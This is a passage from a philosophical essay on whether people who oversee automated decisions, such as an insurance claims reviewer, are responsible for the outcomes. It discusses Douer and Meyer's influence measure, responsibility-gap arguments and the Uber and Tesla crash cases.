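*Z* is the action finally taken, such as approving or denying a claim. The *Y* terms cover everything the automation contributes: the data it collects ($Y_1$ to $Y_m$), its analysis of them ($Y_a$) and the action it selects ($Y_s$). The denominator is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows none of the *Y* terms, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows them all. Douer and Meyer attribute this remaining uncertainty to the human. A score of 0 means that the automation completely determines the action, and a score of 1 means that the action is independent of the automation.

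For a person who makes the final choice after seeing one recommendation, the formula reduces to $H(X \mid Y)/H(X)$, where *X* is the person's choice and *Y* is the recommendation. Suppose that the claims system recommends approval and denial equally often, and that the reviewer departs from it at random in 5% of cases, or 20 claims a day. The reviewer's decisions are then also evenly split, so *H(X)* is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. The uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the recommendation is:

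$$H(X \mid Y) = -(0.05 \log_2 0.05 + 0.95 \log_2 0.95) \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

The score is therefore about 0.29. It falls to about 0.05 if the reviewer departs from only 0.5% of recommendations, or two claims a day.

Assuming that the reviewer departs from recommendations at random keeps the arithmetic simple, because nothing in the system's output could predict the departures. A real reviewer might reject a recommendation because of something odd in the system's summary. The full formula counts the summary as part of the automation's contribution, so that reviewer's score would be lower.

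The score measures unique influence, not good judgment. A reviewer who ignored the system and tossed a coin for every claim would score 1. If the system made two errors in a day, one wrong approval and one wrong denial, a reviewer who read all the files and corrected exactly those two would score about 0.05, the same as a colleague who reversed two recommendations at random. A reviewer who reversed every recommendation would score 0, because anyone who knew the recommendations could still predict the decisions.

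Douer and Meyer applied the model to a hypothetical weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. They assumed a perfectly rational operator with an independent source of information and the final say. Once the system was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's score fell below 20%. It made no difference whether the weapon needed the operator's approval to fire or fired unless the operator stopped it. The operator satisfies any rule that a human must stay "in the loop", but a rational operator will usually follow a system that is much better at the task. Douer and Meyer warn that calling the operator responsible for the outcome may expose them to unjustified legal liability and to self-blame.

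### Whether people judge their influence correctly

These scores bear on felt responsibility only if people's sense of their own contribution rises and falls with them. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments that tested this with 90 students, most of them from an engineering faculty. The students played quality-control workers. In each trial they saw a rectangle and judged from its length whether it was intact or defective, while a red or green signal showed how a classification system had classified it. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so neither the student nor the system could always be right. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

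In the first experiment, 60 students completed 100 trials with each of two systems, one that caught 69% of defects and a stronger one that caught 87%. Half of the students judged rectangles that were fairly easy to tell apart, and the other half had a harder task. In the second experiment, 30 students did the harder task with two systems that were equally good at telling the items apart. One system balanced missed defects against false alarms in the same way as the students' scoring. The other was set so strongly against missing defects that only about half of its red signals were correct.

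Douer and Meyer then compared three numbers. The theoretical score is what the formula gives for a perfectly rational user, and the measured score is what it gives for the students' actual behavior. The self-rating is the average of three answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean a larger contribution by the student.

| Student's task | System | Theoretical score | Measured score | Self-rating |
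|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the average measured score correlated at 0.98 with the theoretical score and at 0.94 with the average self-rating. Students gave themselves less credit where they had contributed less, as one would expect if a weak sense of responsibility can reflect a real lack of influence. However, correlations between six averages can hide large differences between individuals.

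The model's predictions were worst for students who had the hard task and a strong system with the same priorities. They should have followed the system almost every time, but they overestimated their own ability and kept overruling it. In the first experiment they would have done better by following every signal, so their extra influence made the results worse.

In both experiments, the students' self-ratings were tied most closely to how good they thought the system was, and less closely to what they had actually contributed. Someone who overrates a system might therefore feel less responsible than they should, and automation bias could lead people to overrate it.

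The three questions were also about contribution: whether students had used the system's signals, whether they had relied on the signals more than on their own ability, and whether they could have done as well without them. None was about blame or answering for a mistake. Another question asked whether a human who uses the system "remains responsible" for the classification. In the first experiment, students with the hard task and the stronger system rated this 4.3 on average, compared with 2.5 for their own contribution. The comparison is rough because people may use the scale differently for different questions, but the gap would make sense if some students thought that a person can contribute little and still be responsible.

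There is less evidence from real workplaces. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a first applied demonstration of the model, covered only one simple kind of automation and one type of failure.

### The duty to check

A person's influence may be low because they chose not to use it. A reviewer at another insurer might handle 30 claims a day, have time to read every file, and sign nearly all of them unread. If this reviewer departs from 0.5% of recommendations at random, they score 0.05, the same as the reviewer with 400 claims. But they still have a duty to check the files, because otherwise reviewers could reduce their responsibility by checking less.

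Douer and Meyer can accommodate part of this objection. They separate causal from role responsibility, and they treat the theoretical score as a benchmark for the best use of a system. If an ideal reviewer would score 0.30 and the actual one scores 0.05, the actual one probably had less influence than they could have had. But the benchmark depends on what information the ideal reviewer is assumed to have. Even an ideal reviewer would sign nearly everything if they saw only the summary, but they would catch the missing letter if they had the full file. Calculating influence can't settle whether the reviewer had a duty to open the file.

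A later measure has the same problem. An average over many decisions cannot show how someone acted in one of them, so *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) added a score for how reasonable a single choice was. In its example, a system warns of a problem, and the warning alone would make a problem 72% likely. The operator's own observation points strongly the other way, and the two sources together put the probability at 8%. The operator ignores the warning and turns out to be wrong, but the choice still gets the highest score. This improves on the original model by separating influence from judgment. But the calculation starts from the information the person had when they decided, so a reviewer who relied on a convincing but incomplete summary could get a perfect score without looking at the file.

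A reviewer who makes little difference on average can also have complete power over a particular case. The reviewer could have stopped this patient's denial by refusing to sign it. "I make almost no difference here" may therefore be true of the reviewer's work overall and still be a poor excuse for signing this denial.

The best answer to this objection comes from Green's evidence. A reviewer who can open any one file may still be unable to stay alert through 400 claims a day when nearly all of them are in order. If people keep missing a system's errors even after training and explicit instructions to verify its output, an employer who depends on their vigilance expects something few people can do, so one lapse is weak evidence of carelessness. This argument defends the reviewer with 400 claims much better than the one with 30, and it does not defend anyone who has stopped trying.

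### Telling an accurate feeling from a mistaken one

Whether a weak feeling of responsibility is accurate depends on what the person could have done, including what they chose not to do. For a particular decision, it is accurate if the person lacked one of the following through no fault of their own:

- Time to examine the case as carefully as their role requires.
- Information that could have revealed the error. The technicians who operated the Therac-25 had almost none, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had. Only patients' reports of pain suggested otherwise.
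- Authority to overrule the system. The policy guidance that Green surveyed treats this as essential to meaningful oversight. A reviewer who would lose their job for using it has it only on paper.
- A real alternative, meaning another choice that could have led to a better outcome. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a drone-oversight experiment, participants felt less responsible when they had only one action to select, and by this test they were right.

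A capable person who had all four and did not use them is mistaken to feel less responsible. Many cases fall in between, because each condition is a matter of degree. The pilots of Flight 447 had authority, an alternative and a few minutes, but the information reaching them was confusing and at times misleading. The claims reviewer had authority, an alternative and time to read this one file, but no sign that it was the one to read. The reviewer is right to feel less responsible than someone who had read the letter and signed anyway, but wrong to feel that the denial had nothing to do with them.

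The test can also give different results for different decisions by the same person. Suppose the reviewer has known for months that the pace makes proper checking impossible, and could safely have told a manager. They may be right to feel little responsibility for one patient's denial but wrong to feel none for keeping quiet.

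## Whether anyone needs to feel responsible

People who are responsible for a decision may not need to feel responsible for it. The wronged patient wants her treatment, and the insurer could make sure she gets it even if nobody there feels responsible for the denial. Some philosophers go further and argue that people are sometimes better off when nobody is responsible for a decision. Others think that someone who helped cause harm, even blamelessly, should not act as if they had played no part.

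### Protection that does not depend on conscience

Institutions can prevent careless decisions even by people who do not care. The insurer could have senior staff recheck a random sample of denials, and cut managers' bonuses when appeals succeed. Regulators could fine the insurer for each wrongful denial, or make it pay for treatment during an appeal. Someone who favours this approach can still value feelings of responsibility while thinking them unreliable. A reviewer's concern for patients may fade by late afternoon, but a random check is as likely to cover the last denial of the day as the first.

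Compensation need not depend on anyone feeling responsible either. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, suggests that social insurance funds could pay people harmed by automated decisions without making any individual liable. The patient would not have to show that the reviewer, the managers or the developers were at fault. But if every insurer paid the same amount into the fund, the patient's insurer would have little financial reason to fix its summaries, so each insurer's contribution would have to rise with the number of errors it made.

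Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, objects that strict liability settles who pays, but not whether that person deserves blame or how others should treat them. A patient who has received her treatment and compensation might not mind. The more serious limit is a practical one, that somebody still has to care enough to look for faults no rule covers, such as the missing letters.

### Relief from tragic choices

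Danaher's main argument is that responsibility can be a burden that people have good reason to put down. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and every option leaves one of them unmet, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. To explain the doctor's distress, he draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams (not Garrath Williams, who wrote on responsibility as a virtue). Bernard Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire more than conflicts of belief. Someone with two conflicting beliefs can check the facts and drop the false one completely, but someone who wants to spend the summer in two places may go on wanting the one they give up. In the same way, the doctor who saves one patient still feels her duty to the other.

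According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices by convincing themselves that the choice was not tragic, by handing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Self-deception is fragile, and people who accept responsibility for a choice with no right answer can face guilt and unfair blame. Handing the choice to another person often just moves the distress to them, as when social media companies employ moderators to look at traumatic material so that users do not have to. A machine can make the choice without suffering. But Danaher argues that people get the full relief only if they also accept that nobody has to take responsibility for how the machine resolved the conflict. He restricts the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

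The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that delegating a decision does not reduce responsibility for it. In Danaher's version of one of Di Nucci's examples, hospital managers let a machine divide their budget between treatments, and something goes wrong. Di Nucci would hold the managers as responsible as if they had divided the money themselves. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even when the choice itself is not. For example, two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field act sensibly, and they do not decide who gets what. He adds that if a dilemma has no right answer, it was unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome in the first place.

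The comparison with the farmers overlooks that they can ask the arbitrator for reasons and the arbitrator can answer for the division, whereas the hospital's machine cannot answer in that way to the patients who lose out. Danaher also concedes that automation can make a tragic choice harder to ignore, because programmers have to spell out trade-offs that human decision-makers leave vague. He answers that designers could sometimes choose an opaque system instead. But this would spare the managers by depriving patients of an explanation.

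Delegating tragic choices could also be abused. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for using a technology to obscure one's own responsibility, so that others cannot demand an account of what went wrong. An insurer, for example, could describe every denial as a tragic choice about scarce money. As a safeguard, Danaher proposes openly discussing whether a choice really is tragic before anyone delegates it.

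The claims reviewer's case mostly falls outside his argument. The patient had already tried the cheaper drug, so this denial was a mistake rather than a possibly tragic choice about which treatments a limited budget should cover. The reviewer also has not handed the decision over. The law still requires their signature, so they bear the burden of the decision despite having little choice in it.

### Sparing people from wrongdoing

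Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, make a broader argument that does not depend on a dilemma or a psychological burden. They imagine a government choosing between human officials and an AI system to decide who qualifies for financial aid. Both make roughly the same number and kinds of mistakes, some of which deprive people of money they should have had. They assume for the sake of argument that nobody would be responsible for the system's mistakes. If the officials decide, applicants lose just as much, and some officials also become responsible for wronging them. This is bad for the officials, so it gives the government a reason, though not a decisive one, to choose the AI.

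Some of the harms to the officials are familiar, such as punishment, blame and a guilty conscience. More controversially, Munch and colleagues hold that doing wrong makes a person's life go worse even if it has no consequences. They imagine a parent whose daughter, Anna, has been in a fight with Dora. One attacked the other, who acted in self-defence. Even if nobody could ever find out who attacked whom, the parent would hope that Anna was not the attacker.

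An obvious objection is that officials also do good when they decide correctly, and the AI would take that away too. Munch and colleagues reply that the badness of doing wrong may outweigh the value of doing right. Even if the two are equal, people may be more likely to fail than to succeed. They suppose that a right decision is worth +10 to the person who makes it and a wrong one −10, and that officials are right only 40% of the time. The average value of a decision is then:

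$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times (-10) = -2$$

The AI system scores 0 because nobody is responsible for its decisions. Officials who were right 95% of the time would average +9. The AI would score higher than them only if a wrong decision were more than 19 times as bad for the official as a right one is good. The argument therefore matters most for jobs where people often fail or where a single failure is grave.

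The argument from Munch and colleagues also doesn't support keeping people in charge who feel nothing. In another of their examples, Jones, who works in a company's HR department, rejects Black applicants out of habit and stopped caring years ago. Munch and colleagues think his life goes worse because of what he does, whatever he feels about it. The same would be true of a reviewer who carelessly signs denials and doesn't care about them. Their argument, like Danaher's about tragic choices, is a reason to take the reviewer out of the decision altogether, not to keep a human signing and let that person stop caring.

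### Regret without fault

Bernard Williams also gave the best-known reason to think people should feel something about harm they caused without being at fault. In his essay "Moral Luck" he imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders regret the death as a terrible event, but the driver feels what Williams called agent-regret. He regrets the death as something he did, and wants to make up for it if he can.

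Other people will rightly tell the driver that he is not to blame. But Williams thought that in comforting him they assume he has a special relation to the death, which his innocence does not remove. A driver who accepted the reassurance at once and drove on untroubled would seem to be missing something.

Suppose the claims reviewer read the patient's whole file and approved the system's recommendation with proper care, but the doctor's letter had never arrived. The reviewer was not negligent, but on Williams's view they would still have reason to regret the denial as their own act and to want to help put it right. The comparison with the driver is imperfect, because he was at the wheel and saw what happened, while the reviewer added one signature to a process that many people built and may never learn what became of the patient. The smaller the reviewer's part in the denial, the closer their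 regret should be to a bystander's.

Agent-regret also raises a difficulty for Danaher. If the doctor's lingering regret is a fitting response to the patient she could not save, letting a machine make the choice removes that regret, but a patient still dies. Danaher could reply that people would still mourn the patient, and that it helps nobody if one doctor also feels responsible for the death. Whether that reply works depends on whether such feelings do anything for victims.

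### Taking responsibility at will

Williams was mainly describing what a decent person feels. Later philosophers asked whether such a person should also take responsibility, and what doing so changes. In *The Moral of Moral Luck*, Wolf (2001) proposed a nameless virtue, the willingness to take responsibility for more than one is strictly at fault for. It resembles generosity, because someone who has it accepts burdens for the sake of others that nobody could demand of them. Wolf values it partly because taking responsibility acknowledges that people affect one another by accident as well as on purpose. A careful reviewer with this virtue might telephone the patient, explain what went wrong and stay late to hurry the reversal through. A colleague who did only what the job required would have broken no duty, but would lack a good quality.

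David Enoch holds that taking responsibility is an act that changes what a person is responsible for, much as making a promise changes what they have to do. In a 2012 essay he argued that some events lie in the penumbra, or border region, of a person's agency. The lorry driver is not responsible for the child's death, but he can make himself responsible for it, and sometimes he has a duty to. Nobody can take responsibility for the movements of the planets, because those have nothing to do with their agency. The denial is within the careful reviewer's penumbra because they signed it. They could make themselves responsible for it, perhaps simply by apologising, and may have a duty to do so.

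Elinor Mason, in *Ways to Be Blameworthy* (2019), holds that people can even take on a kind of blame when they act without ill will and it is unclear how far the act expresses their agency. Examples include forgetting something important or acting on a bias they did not know they had. Insisting on their innocence may damage their relationship with the person they hurt, so they have a reason to accept that person's complaint. This argument fits a family doctor who overlooked a diagnostic system's mistake and will go on treating the same patient. It fits the careful reviewer less well, because they have no personal relationship with the patient to protect, and a sound decision based on an incomplete file is not a lapse in the way that forgetting is.

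Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI sometimes leaves nobody responsible, although in *AI and Responsibility* he argues that it produces an abundance of responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. Kiener replies that blame requires fault, so agreeing to be blamed cannot make blame fitting if the commander is not at fault, and if she is at fault, she is to blame even without agreeing.

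Kiener argues that people can take on answerability at will. This is a duty to explain the harm to those who suffered it, and it may bring further duties to apologise, ask how the victims are and take precautions against a repetition. He thinks victims have an interest in having a right to an explanation as well as in getting one. The right gives the patient a say in what happens after the harm, because she can insist on it or waive it, just as someone who has received a promise can hold the other person to it or release them.

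Only people involved in developing or using a system can take answerability for what it does. Taking it means most when the person was close to the outcome or played an important part in it. Kiener usually leaves the choice to the individual, but thinks they can have a duty to take it if the harm is severe and no one else could meaningfully do so. The careful reviewer is a good candidate, because they were close to the outcome and can explain the decision. If a manager who controls the process is willing to answer, the reviewer's duty is weaker.

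Enoch and Kiener focus more on the act of taking responsibility than on the feeling. The reviewer could take on answerability for the denial with only mild regret, just as someone can make a binding promise without much enthusiasm. This is an advantage, because people cannot choose what to feel. But it also means these accounts do not show that anyone needs to feel responsible, except that people who feel nothing are unlikely to volunteer.

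### Moral entanglement and the developers

Wolf's and Enoch's ideas also apply to the people who built the system. Goetze draws on both to describe moral entanglement, a relationship in which it is unclear how far a person's agency is involved in the behaviour of someone or something else. If a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up. It would be odd if they only blamed the child, as a stranger at the next table might. Goetze argues that developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, set the goals and judge when training is complete. Even if nobody can fairly blame them for a system's mistake, they should explain it to the victims, try to make amends and change the system.

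If the claims software caused the error, its developers can do more about it than a reviewer who can only apologise. But Goetze also holds that the duty is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, which is why parents usually have more to answer for than citizens do. Applied to work, this has the awkward implication that a developer who regards the job as a vocation would owe the patient more than a colleague who does it to pay the rent, even if they wrote the same code. Dividing the duty according to what each person did and can now change would avoid this.

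### Bearing the weight of a decision

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that something can be missing even when a decision is correct. She thinks that a person whose insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, for example, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for their particular life. She bases this on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. To show this respect, someone has to endorse the decision as right for this person and face how it will affect them.

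Susienka argues that an AI system cannot give a person recognition respect because it lacks self-awareness and does not share human vulnerability. She adds that it judges a person by data about other people. An official who only reports its output does not give recognition respect either.

She comes closer than Enoch or Kiener to making a feeling necessary, because she thinks people should be moved by the life-changing decisions they make about others. She also doubts that a human signature is enough, since people under pressure to conform will seldom overrule the system. The claims reviewer's workload supports her view. It is hard to take in within 72 seconds what a denial will mean for a patient, and nobody could keep doing so 400 times a day.

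The same would be true of a reviewer who used paper files instead of AI. If Susienka is right, insurers could deny people recognition long before they automated anything, and removing the software would not by itself restore it. She accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI's decision, and that the advantages of using AI may sometimes outweigh the loss of recognition.

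Her argument is most convincing for doctors and judges, whose roles already give them duties to particular people. A patient can expect her own doctor to be moved by her situation, but a stranger at an insurance company may owe her only a careful reading of her file.

### What the patient can claim

Two reviewers might each approve a wrong denial without negligence, then reverse it, send the same letter of apology and get the process changed. One is troubled by what happened to the patient and the other feels nothing. An apology implies that the person making it takes the harm to heart, so many people would be disappointed to learn that theirs came from the indifferent reviewer, even though both reviewers did the same things. This suggests that victims value sincerity for its own sake. Whether the feeling makes reviewers more careful is a separate question for experiments.

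The patient can reasonably demand that the reviewer pay attention to what happened to her and truthfully acknowledge their part in it. In most people this would bring some regret, which is good evidence that the attention is real and makes the apology more meaningful. But she does not have a right to the regret itself. Some people can do everything in their power to respond well and still feel very little, perhaps because they are exhausted, and it would be harsh to say that they had wronged her.

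A sincere feeling is not enough either. Someone with authority also has to answer for the decision, whatever the reviewer feels. Suppose the careful reviewer is distraught but has no power to reverse the denial, pay for the treatment or change the process. The patient gets an honest acknowledgement, which is worth something, but not her treatment or any assurance that the next patient will fare better. Kiener's answerability can include a duty to take precautions, which a reviewer without authority cannot fulfil. An insurer that answered complaints by having remorseful reviewers telephone patients might even make things worse, because it is hard to press a claim against someone who is plainly upset.

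### The cost to conscientious workers

Reviewers who already care are the most likely to respond to a demand that they feel responsible. They might open files in their lunch break, call patients in the evening and lie awake over denials they could not have prevented, while their indifferent colleagues carried on as before. The insurer would get extra checking without paying for it, and would have less reason to slow the pace. Danaher's example of content moderators shows how an employer can concentrate distress in a small group of workers for everyone else's benefit. Reviewers who blamed themselves might also be slower to complain about their managers, much as Elish feared that operators who blame themselves will not sue the manufacturer.

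Kiener suggests that employers could make accepting answerability a condition of some jobs, which carries a similar danger. One of his objections to Champagne and Tonkens is that a commander cannot foresee what harm she is accepting liability for, and has no further choice once in the post. A reviewer whose contract made them answerable for every denial would be in much the same position. Kiener argues that a duty to explain is far less burdensome than liability to blame or punishment. That is plausible for a few cases a year, but explaining thousands of denials to angry patients, on behalf of managers who never speak to them, would be a heavy burden. Patients could also easily mistake the person explaining for the person at fault.

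Wolf's comparison with generosity suggests a limit to what employers can ask, because people who are forced to give are not being generous. An insurer that wants its reviewers to feel responsible for patients should first give them time to read the files and authority to act on what they find. Until it does, the managers who set the pace have more reason to feel responsible for wrongful denials than a reviewer who took all the care the job allowed.

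## Whether automation leaves blame intact

Khomkhunsorn argues that the larger problem is people not feeling responsible, but this can be true only if people are still to blame when decisions are automated. He assumes that when a harm done with AI calls for blame, some human deserves it. Other philosophers think that machines can do serious wrongs for which nobody deserves blame.

### The case for a culpability gap

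Matthias contrasted ordinary machines with ones that learn. The manufacturer of a factory press is to blame for an injury if it built the press badly, and the operator is to blame if they ignored the manual. Both can know how the press will behave. A learning machine, however, changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters in use. Its programmers did not write the rules it now follows, and its operator may be unable to discover them. Matthias concluded that neither has the knowledge and control that fair blame requires. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody would be responsible for some of the harm they do.

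In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have already surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and the more it decides for itself, the less its choices are theirs. The officer who sent it out did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for wrongful deaths, so using such weapons would be unethical. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, rejects his conclusion about responsibility gaps but agrees that it makes no sense to hold something responsible if people's reactions cannot affect it.

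Danaher added a psychological problem, which he called the retribution gap, in a 2016 article. When people suffer a serious wrong, they want to see someone punished. A robot is not a suitable target, and the humans behind it may not deserve punishment. Danaher feared that the public would then punish a scapegoat or lose trust in the law. This gap could exist even if nobody was at fault, because a bereaved family may still want someone punished after hearing that nobody was to blame.

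### Indirect control and blameless harm

Sven Nyholm replied in 2018 that robots rarely act alone. People give a self-driving car or military robot its goals, monitor its performance, and can update or withdraw it. He compared these people to supervisors in a collaboration, who can be responsible for work they do not do themselves. Himmelreich and Köhler reach a similar conclusion by requiring less control for responsibility, the approach Khomkhunsorn borrowed.

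On this view, Sparrow's officer can be to blame without having chosen the target. If the officer knew the aircraft might attack soldiers who had surrendered, sending it anyway was reckless. The reply works well when people know what kind of harm to expect, even if they don't know when or where it will happen, but less well when the machine does something nobody had reason to foresee.

For those cases, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023, much as Khomkhunsorn does, that if everyone took reasonable care, no one is to blame for the harm and no culprit is missing. They think we should worry instead that people may lack the control they ought to have over a machine.

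Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones: difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and poor distribution of control. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, shows how not knowing who is to blame differs from nobody being to blame. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the ship was poorly designed. Several people were at fault, but it was hard to establish how much each had contributed.

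This is a good answer to Matthias when a harm really was nobody's fault. It is less satisfying when a group could have prevented the harm but no single member could. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's road crash is such a case. Calling it blameless treats it like a lightning strike, even though people built the car and profited from selling it. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp can reply that somebody should have organised the group better, but then they need to identify a person who had that duty and could have carried it out.

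### Having to answer without being at fault

Kiener accepts that nobody may be at fault for a harm done with AI but denies that this leaves nobody responsible. He argues that AI produces an abundance of responsible people, which goes further than his work on taking on answerability voluntarily. He holds that people must answer for a harm, whether or not they volunteer, if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own, must answer for it because he caused the harm and all drivers have an obligation to prevent accidents. The driver owes the child's parents an explanation, though it can be short, perhaps only that he did his best and could not have stopped in time.

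Kiener bases this on Gardner's idea that when someone fails to do something they had a reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver tried to protect pedestrians and failed. Kiener thinks the driver's next best thing includes answering to the family, because treating the death as mere bad luck would disrespect them.

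Many people can meet Kiener's two conditions when a harm involves AI. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up and skids. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but both Carol and Dan must answer for it. Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices for everyone when more people share it. A small contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer but does not remove it, though victims may reasonably approach the main contributors first.

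By this test, the claims reviewer, the managers and the developers would all have to answer to the patient, even if few or none of them were to blame. Kiener allows that people can avoid blame by showing that they took due care, so his argument does not support Khomkhunsorn's premise about culpability. But Khomkhunsorn could use it to argue that if people must answer for harms that were not their fault, they can fail to take up that duty. An accountability gap could then open even where Matthias is right that nobody is to blame.

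### When losing the feeling supplies an excuse

The premises of Khomkhunsorn's argument are also in tension. He explains the loss of ownership partly by automation bias, which is a normal human response to a reliable machine. But people judge negligence by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. Nearly everyone in Skitka's experiment followed the automated aid's wrong instructions, so nobody who did so was unusually careless. The more AI weakens people's sense of responsibility, then, the better their excuse might be. At the extreme, nobody who stopped feeling responsible would be to blame, and the cases that concern Khomkhunsorn would not arise.

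He can reply that a common failing is not always excusable. Most drivers sometimes break the speed limit, for example. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. But a common failing is a better excuse when people cannot reasonably be expected to avoid it, and staying alert through 400 claims a day is harder than buying a radio.

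Whether automation excuses a reviewer depends on what it took away from them. A reviewer who never meets patients may stop caring about them but can still open a file, so they remain to blame even though they no longer feel responsible. Another reviewer may care a great deal but, after 300 correct recommendations in a row, fail to notice that the next one looks odd. That reviewer still feels responsible but may be much less to blame. If a reviewer thinks the system is in charge, the excuse depends on whether they had good grounds for thinking so, such as assurances from the insurer that it hardly ever makes mistakes.

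This limits Khomkhunsorn's argument but doesn't defeat it. The argument depends on there being people who have lost their sense of ownership but could still have acted well. Of the causes he lists, the moral buffer is the most likely to produce such people, but there is much better evidence for automation bias, which is more likely to excuse the people it affects.

### Tracing fault to an earlier choice

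Khomkhunsorn's example of a drunk driver suggests another way a reviewer could still be to blame. The driver is to blame because he chose to drink, and a reviewer who can no longer stay alert might likewise be to blame for having allowed that to happen.

Philosophers call this tracing, and it requires an earlier moment when the person had a real choice and could foresee the danger. Manuel Vargas argued in 2005 that many failings cannot be traced to such a moment. Everyone knows that alcohol impairs driving, and ordering another drink is a definite act, whereas complacency builds up over months of uneventful work, and a reviewer may not realise that their checking has become a formality. They may have taken the job because they needed one, before they knew anything about the system.

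Tracing works better if something has alerted the person to the problem. A reviewer who learned in March that they had missed three obvious errors and then changed nothing has a poor excuse for missing a fourth in April.

Tracing blame can also lead to somebody else, such as the managers, who could foresee how the pace they set would affect checking. If most of the blame shifts to them, some human is still to blame. Automation bias, distance from patients and lost practice might explain why the reviewer feels little responsibility for the denial, but Khomkhunsorn would need a different explanation for why a manager who never uses the system feels none.

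### Two drivers who were not watching

Courts have to decide who pays and who deserves punishment, though they seldom settle such questions in general terms. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was behind the wheel. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

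Uber faced no criminal charges. According to Fortune (2019), a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" by the company, although federal investigators had found that the car's automatic braking was disabled to make it behave less erratically, leaving the driver to intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash mainly to Vasquez looking at her phone instead of the road. It also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers inadequately and doing too little about automation complacency.

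Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, so the conviction is a formal finding of culpability, although a plea bargain also reflects what each side fears from a trial. Uber settled with Herzberg's family without any court deciding whether the company was at fault. Only the driver was convicted, so the outcome partly resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and complacency excuses a wandering mind better than it excuses repeatedly looking at a phone.

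A Florida case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, gives a fuller record of what a driver knew. In April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

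The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the pretrial evidence. McGee testified that he had known it was his job to watch the road and react to stop signs, even with Autopilot on, but he also said he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but did not warn him of them or brake. Someone can therefore know that they are responsible for a task and still leave it to a machine.

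The same record makes it easy to trace McGee's fault to earlier choices. In three months of owning the car he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot cut out because he was not paying attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Tesla wrote in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it on roads like this one.

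Anyone who offers automation as an excuse also has to show that it caused the lapse. Cummings, who developed the idea of the moral buffer, was an expert witness for the victims' side. She conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even in a car without Autopilot.

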